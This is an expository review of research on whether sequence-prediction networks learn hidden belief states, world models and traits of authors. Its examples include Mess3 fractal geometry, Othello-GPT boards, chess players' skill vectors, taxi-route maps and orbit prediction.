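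Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where a corner represents certainty about one of the three states. The points an ideal reader can reach form a fractal made of smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each letter the reader might have seen last.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from Mess3. The transformer had four layers, and its final layer represented each position with 64 activations. The researchers ran all possible inputs through the trained network and used linear regression to map the 64 activations to the three probabilities in the belief state. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

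A flexible enough regression might find a pattern in anything, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map put every point near the middle of the triangle. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) connects the pattern to attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. On that account, attention moves information within the triangle. Recurrent networks form the same pattern.

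By calculation, the floor for Mess3 lies between 1.11 and 1.17 bits per letter, which is high given that blind guessing loses 1.58. A predictor that uses only the last letter can reach 1.24, and one that uses the last two can reach 1.17, so all the earlier letters together can reduce the loss by at most about 0.06 bits per letter. Those earlier letters also determine the finer detail of the fractal, much of which the network reproduced. The network therefore learned the structure despite the high floor and the small remaining gain, which counts against the fifth step of the objection. However, this network had nothing else to learn, while a language model can reduce its loss more by learning many other things.

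Another reason for caution is that the fractal is less surprising than it looks. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to compute the probability of each letter. That probability is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the letter's state, so the predictions are a shrunken copy of the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can tell the two apart.

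### Beliefs that the next token does not need

A second source, Random-Random-XOR, repeatedly emits two random bits, then a 0 if they match or a 1 if they differ. Its irreducible loss is two thirds of a bit per token. The source has five hidden states, and an ideal predictor passes through 36 belief states about them. Many of these belief states give the same probabilities for the next token.

Zero-One-Random shows why a predictor should still distinguish such belief states. At the start of a text, after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "0, 1" also determines the exact position in the sequence, so a 0 must follow the random bit. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next token would predict the token after that less accurately.

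Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. These closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to next-token prediction, presumably because they reduced the loss on later tokens.

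The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens at every step, so unlike a recurrent network, it doesn't have to store everything it will need in one place. Training happened to produce the linear pattern, but the task doesn't require a linear code, since someone has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts this source perfectly without one.

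### Why a reader can need more states than the source

The belief states and the updates between them form another hidden Markov model, called the mixed-state presentation. For Zero-One-Random it has seven states. The reader can pass through four of them while still unsure of the position, and cycles through the other three once the position is known. For Mess3 it has infinitely many states, although the source has only three, because the reader has to track how likely each source state is, and nearly every new history gives slightly different odds.

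This is normal for hidden Markov models. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) traces the result to the statistician David Blackwell in the 1950s. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compared the smallest predictor with the smallest generator for binary sources in which each symbol depends only on the previous symbol. The gap was widest when the symbols were almost independent, so a text that looks nearly random can require a relatively large model to predict well.

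In practice, a predictor can do well enough with approximate beliefs. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, divide the space of belief states into small cells and treat all the beliefs in a cell as the same. For a noisier version of Mess3, halving the information lost about the future takes at most about 3.7 times as many cells. A neural network doesn't need to store cells, because two numbers specify a point in the triangle of belief states.

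These results make precise Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, and they don't depend on any computation being infeasible. They are also evidence against the view that predictors simulate authors. A simulation of Mess3 would be in one of three states at a time, as the source is, but the trained network assigns a probability to each. As with the coins, these probabilities are information about the author but not a model of an agent.

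Some hidden structure doesn't help a predictor. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state source for which an observer can hold infinitely many different beliefs about its hidden state, all of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The source's output is indistinguishable from fair coin flips, so a perfect predictor needs only one state. They call such cases rare among hidden Markov models.

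*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, from October 2026, adds a theoretical reason not to infer simulation from low loss. It considers a network that stops reading tokens and repeatedly updates its internal state from its own previous state. Even if the network has the lowest possible next-token loss, the error in its state can grow in proportion to the number of these updates. This can happen because part of the state has no effect on the next-token probabilities, so the loss doesn't penalise errors in it. A network would have to run forward in this way to simulate an author's thoughts ahead of the text, and low token loss does not guarantee that it can.

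The same paper proves that the loss determines a sufficient internal summary only up to an invertible change of coordinates. Two equally good networks could therefore store the same belief state in different directions, which is one reason researchers have to fit a new probe to each network.

### Many sources in one corpus

Mess3 is a single source, while a language model's training data comes from millions of people. Each document usually has the same author throughout, so its statistics differ from those of the whole corpus, no matter how long the document is. For example, someone could read Anna's coin flips forever without learning what Ben's look like. Mathematicians call such a mixture of sources non-ergodic.

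A predictor of a mixed corpus has to infer both which source generated the current sequence and that source's current hidden state. For written text, *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* describes how a reader might narrow down the source, first by language, then by genre, author, and attitude.

In the paper's experiments, the losses of trained transformers approached those of an ideal predictor. When the source is one of very many coins with different biases, the power law gives the extra loss from not knowing which coin it is as about 1/(2ℓ) nats per flip after ℓ flips, or 0.005 nats after 100 flips and 0.0025 after 200. The loss on an individual source can rise before it falls. Given a fair coin, the networks at first did worse with more context, because the first few flips made a biased coin look more likely.

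The ideal loss on one author's text also depends on who else is in the corpus. The same flips by Anna would be easier to predict in a corpus of her work alone than in one that also included Ben's.

In another experiment in the paper, the training texts came from two imitation books made mostly of filler words, one about Mr. Dursley and the other about Mr. Wonka. The trained model was uncertain about the name the first time it appeared in a text but predicted it confidently after that. The paper attributes this to induction heads, attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Once "Mr. Wonka" has appeared, the network can predict "Wonka" after the next "Mr." without representing anything else about the book. This supports the fourth step of the objection. Falling loss along a text shows that a network benefits from clues about the source,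 but those clues may be as little as a repeated name.

### Several hidden variables at once

Authors differ in many traits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits. If a network had to represent each combination separately, modelling authors would soon require more capacity than it has.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of the processes' outputs appeared as one of 432 tokens, with nothing to show that it had parts. A belief state over all the combinations varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate belief states need only 10 dimensions in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, although the network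 had room for many more. The number of dimensions needed to track several traits can therefore be closer to a sum than to a product, which makes it more plausible that a language model tracks many facts about an author.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so representing them separately loses information. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions early in training, and under heavy noise they used more only later. Sutskever's argument assumes that a limited network will tend to learn the structure of its source. These networks tended to represent the processes separately even when that made their predictions worse, so the structure that a network learns first need not be the true one.

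Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the output of interacting agents, a setup closer to text written by authors. Each agent is a small automaton with a memory, and its output becomes the other's input. Linear probes recovered a separate belief state for each of two agents almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal reader with the substituted belief. In this case the network used the beliefs as well as storing them, though the method didn't work for every source they tried.

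"Agent" is a loose term for these automata. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of tokens, whatever produced them, can be described as two such automata responding to each other. Finding that a network has separate beliefs about two "agents" therefore doesn't show that it represents anything with goals.

In one of their experiments, an ideal reader who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions for its beliefs. When the researchers hid either agent's outputs, it needed about 22, because it could no longer track the agents separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one agent's outputs were hidden. Someone who reads only one side of a correspondence is in a similar position, and much published writing responds to things the reader can't see.

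### From small sources to language models

In most of these experiments, researchers chose sources with a handful of hidden states and trained networks only on their output, until the loss was close to the lowest possible. Two 2026 studies relax some of these conditions.

Balcells and colleagues tested six open language models on 40 hidden Markov sources, 30 of them newly designed. They put 20,000 letters from one source at a time in the prompt, without training the models on them. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and for most of the sources this was more than the next-token probabilities could explain. Changing the belief state inside a model shifted its predictions towards those the new state implied. Training on ordinary text had evidently given these models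 some general ability to track the hidden state of an unfamiliar source.

The ability was modest, as the models typically predicted about as well as a reader who knew the source but saw only the last three to five letters, and the sources had been selected because the models could predict them well. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the next token influences later predictions.

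Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, kept the known hidden variable but embedded it in text resembling English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The hidden variable was the choice of direction, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new transformer on the documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal reader who knew how the text was made.

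The probe reached an R² of only 0.49. It reached 0.41 on the same documents with a network trained on similar text in which the variable jumped at random to any of the other seven directions. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the traces each direction leaves in the text, and only about 0.08 comes from having learned how the variable moves. Jerpelea notes that most of the network's activity is devoted to ordinary features of language, while the planted variable supplies only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token.

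Those figures fit the objection from irreducible loss, since the transformer only partly tracked a variable that had a small effect on the text. But 0.05 nats per token is more than 2,000 times the average reduction in loss from solving the detective novel, so the experiment can't show what happens to facts about an author that affect predictions as rarely as the novel's solution does. Shai and colleagues expected in 2024 that a full belief state for real language would need more dimensions than a network has. A language model would then have to compress it, and they left open which distinctions would survive.

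## Othello and chess transcripts: boards and players' skill

A transcript of a board game lists only the moves, but the moves determine where every piece stands, so researchers can compute the board exactly and check whether a network represents it. The next move is still partly unpredictable. When people play the games, the two players are the transcript's authors, and researchers often know how skilled they are without giving the network that information.

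### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as "D3, E3", with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 playable squares.

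The author of these games was a script with no strategy, so there was no player to model, and the entropy floor was high. Four squares are legal on the first move, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 2 bits there, and its loss is 3.3 bits whenever ten squares are legal. But knowing the board still improves prediction a great deal. Suppose that halfway through a game, 10 of the 30 empty squares are legal. A predictor that knows only which squares are empty has a loss of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, so knowing the colours of the discs would save it 1.6 bits on that move.

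After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, with one hidden layer, was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

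To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared those with the N moves the network rated most likely. The two lists differed by an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

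Li and colleagues trained another network on about 110,000 games between human players. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probes were wrong on over 9% of squares. Its predictions also depended on many squares irrelevant to whether a move was legal, presumably because strong players choose moves for strategic reasons. With so few games, we can't tell much about how the network represented the players.

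### A board made of local rules

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. When the researchers instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white.

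This code suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players if discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", so the network needs to learn it only once. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't undo this alternation. Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour.

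Othello-GPT represents the board, which the script also tracks, but it can't be simulating the script step by step. The script updates its board after every move, up to 60 times a game. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do the same, and Othello-GPT has eight.

OthelloGPT seems to rely heavily on many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

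Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting short decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the board. The trees predicted activation well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons whose rules detected a particular pattern of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of a move that was legal because of that pattern fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The network therefore relies partly on these rules, but it must have other mechanisms too, because most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability.

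In the second half of a game, the network sometimes computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few empty squares are left, it may use simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs.

The fourth step of the objection assumes that a predictor will use simpler methods instead of a model. In Othello-GPT, the model consists largely of such methods. Hundreds of local rules, some unreliable, together produce a representation of the board that is nearly always right and that affects the predictions. A network might similarly build a model of an author from many crude cues about spelling, tone and subject. But knowing the Othello board can lower the loss on a single move by more than a bit, and few facts about authors help that much.

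### Facts that don't help with the next token

Many squares on an Othello board have no effect on which moves are legal next. It may seem odd that training on the next move should lead a network to represent them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, show that the training signal for a feature at a given point in the text can come from three places:

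- **Direct learning:** the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature helps with later tokens, because the network can look back at activations it has already computed.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature helps somewhere else in a text, and the network computes it here too because it uses the same weights at every position.

They trained a network on random Othello games, then repeated the training run and split every weight update into these three parts. Direct learning helped the network represent squares that affected the next legal moves, but had no detectable effect on the other squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing helped it learn those other squares, which probes could read less accurately than the squares that affected the next legal moves. This helps explain why other researchers had found Othello-GPT's representation of the board unreliable when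 different positions allow the same next moves.

The same three signals apply to facts about authors. Knowing that a writer wrongly believes a meeting is on Tuesday may not help predict the next word, but it could help forty words later, and training can reward the network for working it out early. The small transformers trained on hidden Markov sources also kept distinctions that were needed only to predict later tokens. The value of author information therefore depends on its effect on later tokens as well as the next one.

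Rofin and colleagues tested how much pre-caching matters for language by training small models on children's stories. When they blocked the signal from later tokens, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, although the models learned simple grammar just as well. The researchers did not look for features of authors.

### Estimating a chess player's rating

Unlike random Othello games, human chess games have players to model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. The input was move text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

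The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had diverged from the games in the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe, choosing among 13 possibilities for each square, identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

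Karvonen tested whether the network used this board by deleting a piece from the activations while leaving the transcript unchanged. He chose a piece that the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 41% to 92%.

He then probed positions between turns 25 and 35 for whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size. Some evidence of skill can therefore be read from the moves without training the network, but training made much more of it available.

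Karvonen tested whether this information affected play. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "skill vector". He then added this vector to the network's activations or subtracted it from them, both in ordinary games and in games that began with 20 random moves.

| Larger network's score against Stockfish | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
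|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The falls in the last column are weak evidence, because damage almost anywhere in a network could make it play worse, though this one still made legal moves over 98% of the time. The improvement after random moves is harder to explain away. Karvonen suggests that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak play. His rating probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost performance. A similar mechanism may explain Janus's example of a model that answered better when asked how a very clever AI would reply.

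The skill vector may contain more than skill, since strong and weak players also differ in their openings and in the positions they reach. The chess network is still the clearest small case of a network learning a fact about the author from prediction alone. OpenAI's sentiment neuron also tracked a fact about the author, but reviewers usually state their opinions outright, while the chess network has to infer a player's skill from the moves.

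### How much the rating is worth

The accuracy of Karvonen's probe also gives a rough idea of how much loss the rating could save. Suppose that a set of games contains equal numbers by weak and strong players with the white pieces, so that learning White's group is worth at most 1 bit. If a probe can identify the group 90.5% of the time, the moves must carry at least

1 − 0.905 log₂(1/0.905) − 0.095 log₂(1/0.095) = 0.55 bits

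of information about it. By the same accounting as for the coin-flippers, telling an ideal predictor the group in advance would save it between 0.55 and 1 bit over the first 30 or so turns. With two moves per turn, this is between 0.009 and 0.017 bits per move. As with the coins, a predictor that ignored the evidence would lose at least that much and go on losing.

For comparison, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 1.387 nats, or 2.0 bits, per move for a small model of human play. The two sets of games differ, but the ideal predictor's saving is probably less than 1% of the total loss. In Karvonen's transcripts, where a move takes five or six characters, that is two or three thousandths of a bit per character. Most of his games were also between players rated 1550 to 1900, who are harder to tell apart. A network can evidently learn an author variable even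 when doing so would barely reduce its loss.

Knowing the players' rating improves prediction much more on some moves than on others. If strong players find a winning move 80% of the time and weak players 40%, knowing which group is playing reduces the average loss on that move by 0.12 bits. If the move is an obvious recapture that strong players make 99% of the time and weak players 97%, the reduction is 0.004 bits. Skill also takes time to infer from the moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), a paper on statistical models of move sequences, reports an accuracy of up to 31.7% in sorting players into seven skill groups from the first 16 moves.

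A predictor could use more than players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues' largest model, Maia-3, receives both players' ratings as input and correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves. In smaller versions, adding the previous seven positions to the current one raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. They think the history probably helps by providing information about the player. But adding 31 earlier positions worked no better than adding seven. If the gain came from a fixed trait, more evidence should keep helping, as it did with the coins. The recent positions may instead reveal something temporary, such as a plan, or which piece the opponent has just moved.

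Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a larger gain of 5.24 percentage points from showing a model the last 20 moves. Without those moves, the model's accuracy was only about 48%, so some of the gain may make up for a weaker model. Adding the time left on the clock raised accuracy by another 2.38 points. A transcript of moves doesn't include the clock, so for a predictor that sees only the moves, some of the effect of time pressure belongs to the entropy floor. That part stops being irreducible once the predictor can see the clock.

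The floor also seems to differ between players. Monroe and colleagues found that larger models improved their predictions of strong players several times as much as their predictions of weak players. For players of low and middling skill, accuracy levelled off at around 50%. They suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, while strong players' moves are consistent but hard to work out. A curve that averages over everyone could therefore look flat while the model still has a lot to learn about the strongest players. (They infer this from how accuracy changes with model size, and did not measure the floor directly.)

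### Skill estimates and agent models

A skill estimate is information about the author that the network uses, but it isn't an agent model, because it represents no beliefs or goals. It works more like the running number for Anna and Ben. Nearly all chess players are trying to win, so inferring a player's goal would do little to improve prediction.

A player who leaves a queen undefended has usually failed to notice a threat. A network that models the player as an agent with beliefs might represent that the player hasn't seen the bishop on b2, and predict the next few moves accordingly. A network with only a skill estimate would predict that players at this level overlook such threats fairly often. Karvonen's experiments can't distinguish a network that represents the specific oversight from one that represents only a general tendency to make mistakes.

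Changing the skill level can nevertheless affect more than a model's error rate. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined a model that takes a rating as input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 reduced the probability of its most probable piece-losing blunder by more than half for pawns, knights and rooks, and by a third for bishops. At the higher rating, the model's choice of move also became fixed in later layers. It may therefore do more calculation when predicting stronger players, but this would not show that the calculation resembles theirs.

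Research on another chess network offers more direct evidence of looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. But Leela was trained to play well, using games against itself. A network that calculates good moves for itself need not represent what a human opponent is planning. If a predictor of human play also calculated good moves, it would still have to work out how much of that calculation the player had done.

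### Playing better than anyone in the training data

Karvonen's skill vector improved play by shifting the model's predictions towards those it would make for stronger players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models that played better than any player in their training data, without identifying a stronger player. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. When the models almost always played the move they rated most likely, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players in its training data.

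The method uses a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves at random with the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures give more weight to the most likely moves, and near zero the model always picks the top one.

Suppose ten weak players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that none of the others would make. A model with the lowest possible loss will give the best move a probability of 40% and each of the ten mistakes 6%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, because the players' errors are spread over ten moves and each is less probable than the best move.

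Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible loss, sampled at a temperature of 1, can't outperform the best player in its data if every player is equally likely to have produced each move. In that case, its average result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature can overcome this limit, even when the data come from a single player who makes random mistakes.

Sampling at low temperature doesn't help when players make the same mistake. If all ten players fall into one trap 60% of the time, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this may be why the third model failed to improve. Players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choices than the weaker groups did, at least in positions common enough to compare. Random errors alone may explain why a player rated 1000 is weaker than one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap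 between 1500 and 2000.

For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. This uneven pattern fits the explanation, because a weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

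A predictor can therefore exceed its authors in another way, besides the ones Yudkowsky described. The improvement comes from averaging the ten players' moves and then choosing the most popular one, so the model doesn't have to simulate any of them, or someone wiser, as Sutskever's extrapolation would require. No player in the data would play as it does. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that they have shown only that the model removes errors, not that it discovers ideas a human expert couldn't have.

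Some skill inference may still be involved. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes a simple average over all the players. They acknowledge that weighting the players by the evidence could change their result, but leave this for future work. A network like Karvonen's does give more weight to strong players after a series of good moves. Because a low-temperature model avoids blunders, its own transcript should look increasingly like the games of the best players in its data, and its predictions may shift towards theirs.

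## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the expected model

Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. In two later studies, a group led by Keyon Vafa tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes had learned a street map, and whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. In both studies the networks predicted very well but behaved as if they had not learned the expected model. Randomness can't explain the second result, because a planet's past positions determine its next one.

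### Routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on directions for New York taxi rides. The taxi records contained only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers filled in the routes in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly altering street lengths, and a random walk. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a series of turns such as "N, NW, E" and an end-of-ride token, and trained separate transformers on each kind of route. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

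All the networks did well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in over 90% of examples. The shortest-path network produced the true shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of origin and destination.

Predicting legal next moves can be weak evidence of a model, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because every column is a legal move until one fills up. If the players choose columns at random, its loss also equals the entropy floor until a column fills up.

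The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, suggests a stricter test. Two situations are different if some series of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. That series may have to be long, as in the tall Connect 4, so looking one move ahead can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

- **Sequence compression.** Take two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
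- **Sequence distinction.** Take two routes that lead to different situations, and find the shortest continuations that are possible after only one of them. The network should accept these after that route and not after the other.

A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. For the distinction metric, precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. The researchers also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and counted how many routes remained valid.

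| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) | Valid with no detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes, using real streets wherever the routes permitted. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they took routes from the real map and added random errors at the same rate, the reconstruction was much closer to the real map. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

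Some of these failures follow from the training data. An ideal predictor of shortest paths would give a legal but roundabout turn a probability of zero, so it would also do badly on the distinction test, which counts every legal continuation. The training data also doesn't show what to do after a detour, because a taxi on the shortest path never takes one. The low compression score is harder to explain this way. The shortest route onward depends only on the taxi's location and destination, so an ideal predictor should pass the compression test.

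Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every valid sequence, however rare, it has recovered the whole map. But log loss weights sequences by how often they occur, so a network could be at the entropy floor for shortest paths and still predict nonsense after one wrong turn.

### Inside the taxi network

A network may produce a bad route because its map is bad or because it has lost its place on a good one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a turn, a linear probe found the correct next intersection in 89% of cases.

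They then tested whether the network used this information. They took rides that had reached an intersection next to the destination and edited the activations to place the taxi at a different neighbouring intersection. The network chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in 93% of 200 cases after the edit, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections.

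The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, a different intersection can become more active, and the network may then predict a turn that is illegal where the taxi is. This tends to happen late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such positions make up 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of positions in the test that produced the impossible map. If the network gave illegal turns a tenth of its probability at every such position, its average training loss would rise by only about 0.0001 nats per token.

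When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

In the two shortest-path networks, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections by the same criterion. (The earlier probe's score of over 90% was an average over examples, which is easier to achieve.) Both networks did represent and use the direction of the destination. That direction and some local knowledge may be nearly enough to predict routes that always follow the shortest path.

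Training for longer also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance on the random walks had not converged after one pass through the data, which was all the training the original networks received. After six passes, a network trained only on next tokens scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. The researchers then added a second objective, which trained the network so that its next internal state could be predicted from its current state and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and valid routes to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once also improves compression, but Teoh and colleagues saw no such gain.

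They prove that a network that meets both objectives perfectly must have a belief state at each position, which next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee. The second objective made next-token prediction slightly worse on ordinary web text, by about 0.03 nats per token, but on children's stories it made the internal states more informative about tokens up to 20 places ahead. So a network can have lower log loss than another and still have a less useful summary of what it has read.

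### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would also get from orbits to the force. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on lists of coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its typical error one step ahead was about a two-thousandth of the spread of the orbit.

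They tested it with what they call an inductive-bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this does not look at activations. It measures how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples:

1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned. For orbits, this is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets. In each one, the output is a different simple function of that state.
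3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how closely their outputs for one input track their outputs for another.
5. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. If the network generalises from the state, the same pairs of inputs should go together for both.

The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

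The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions, to find the law they implied. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. One sample of systems gave cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and four other samples each gave a different formula. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

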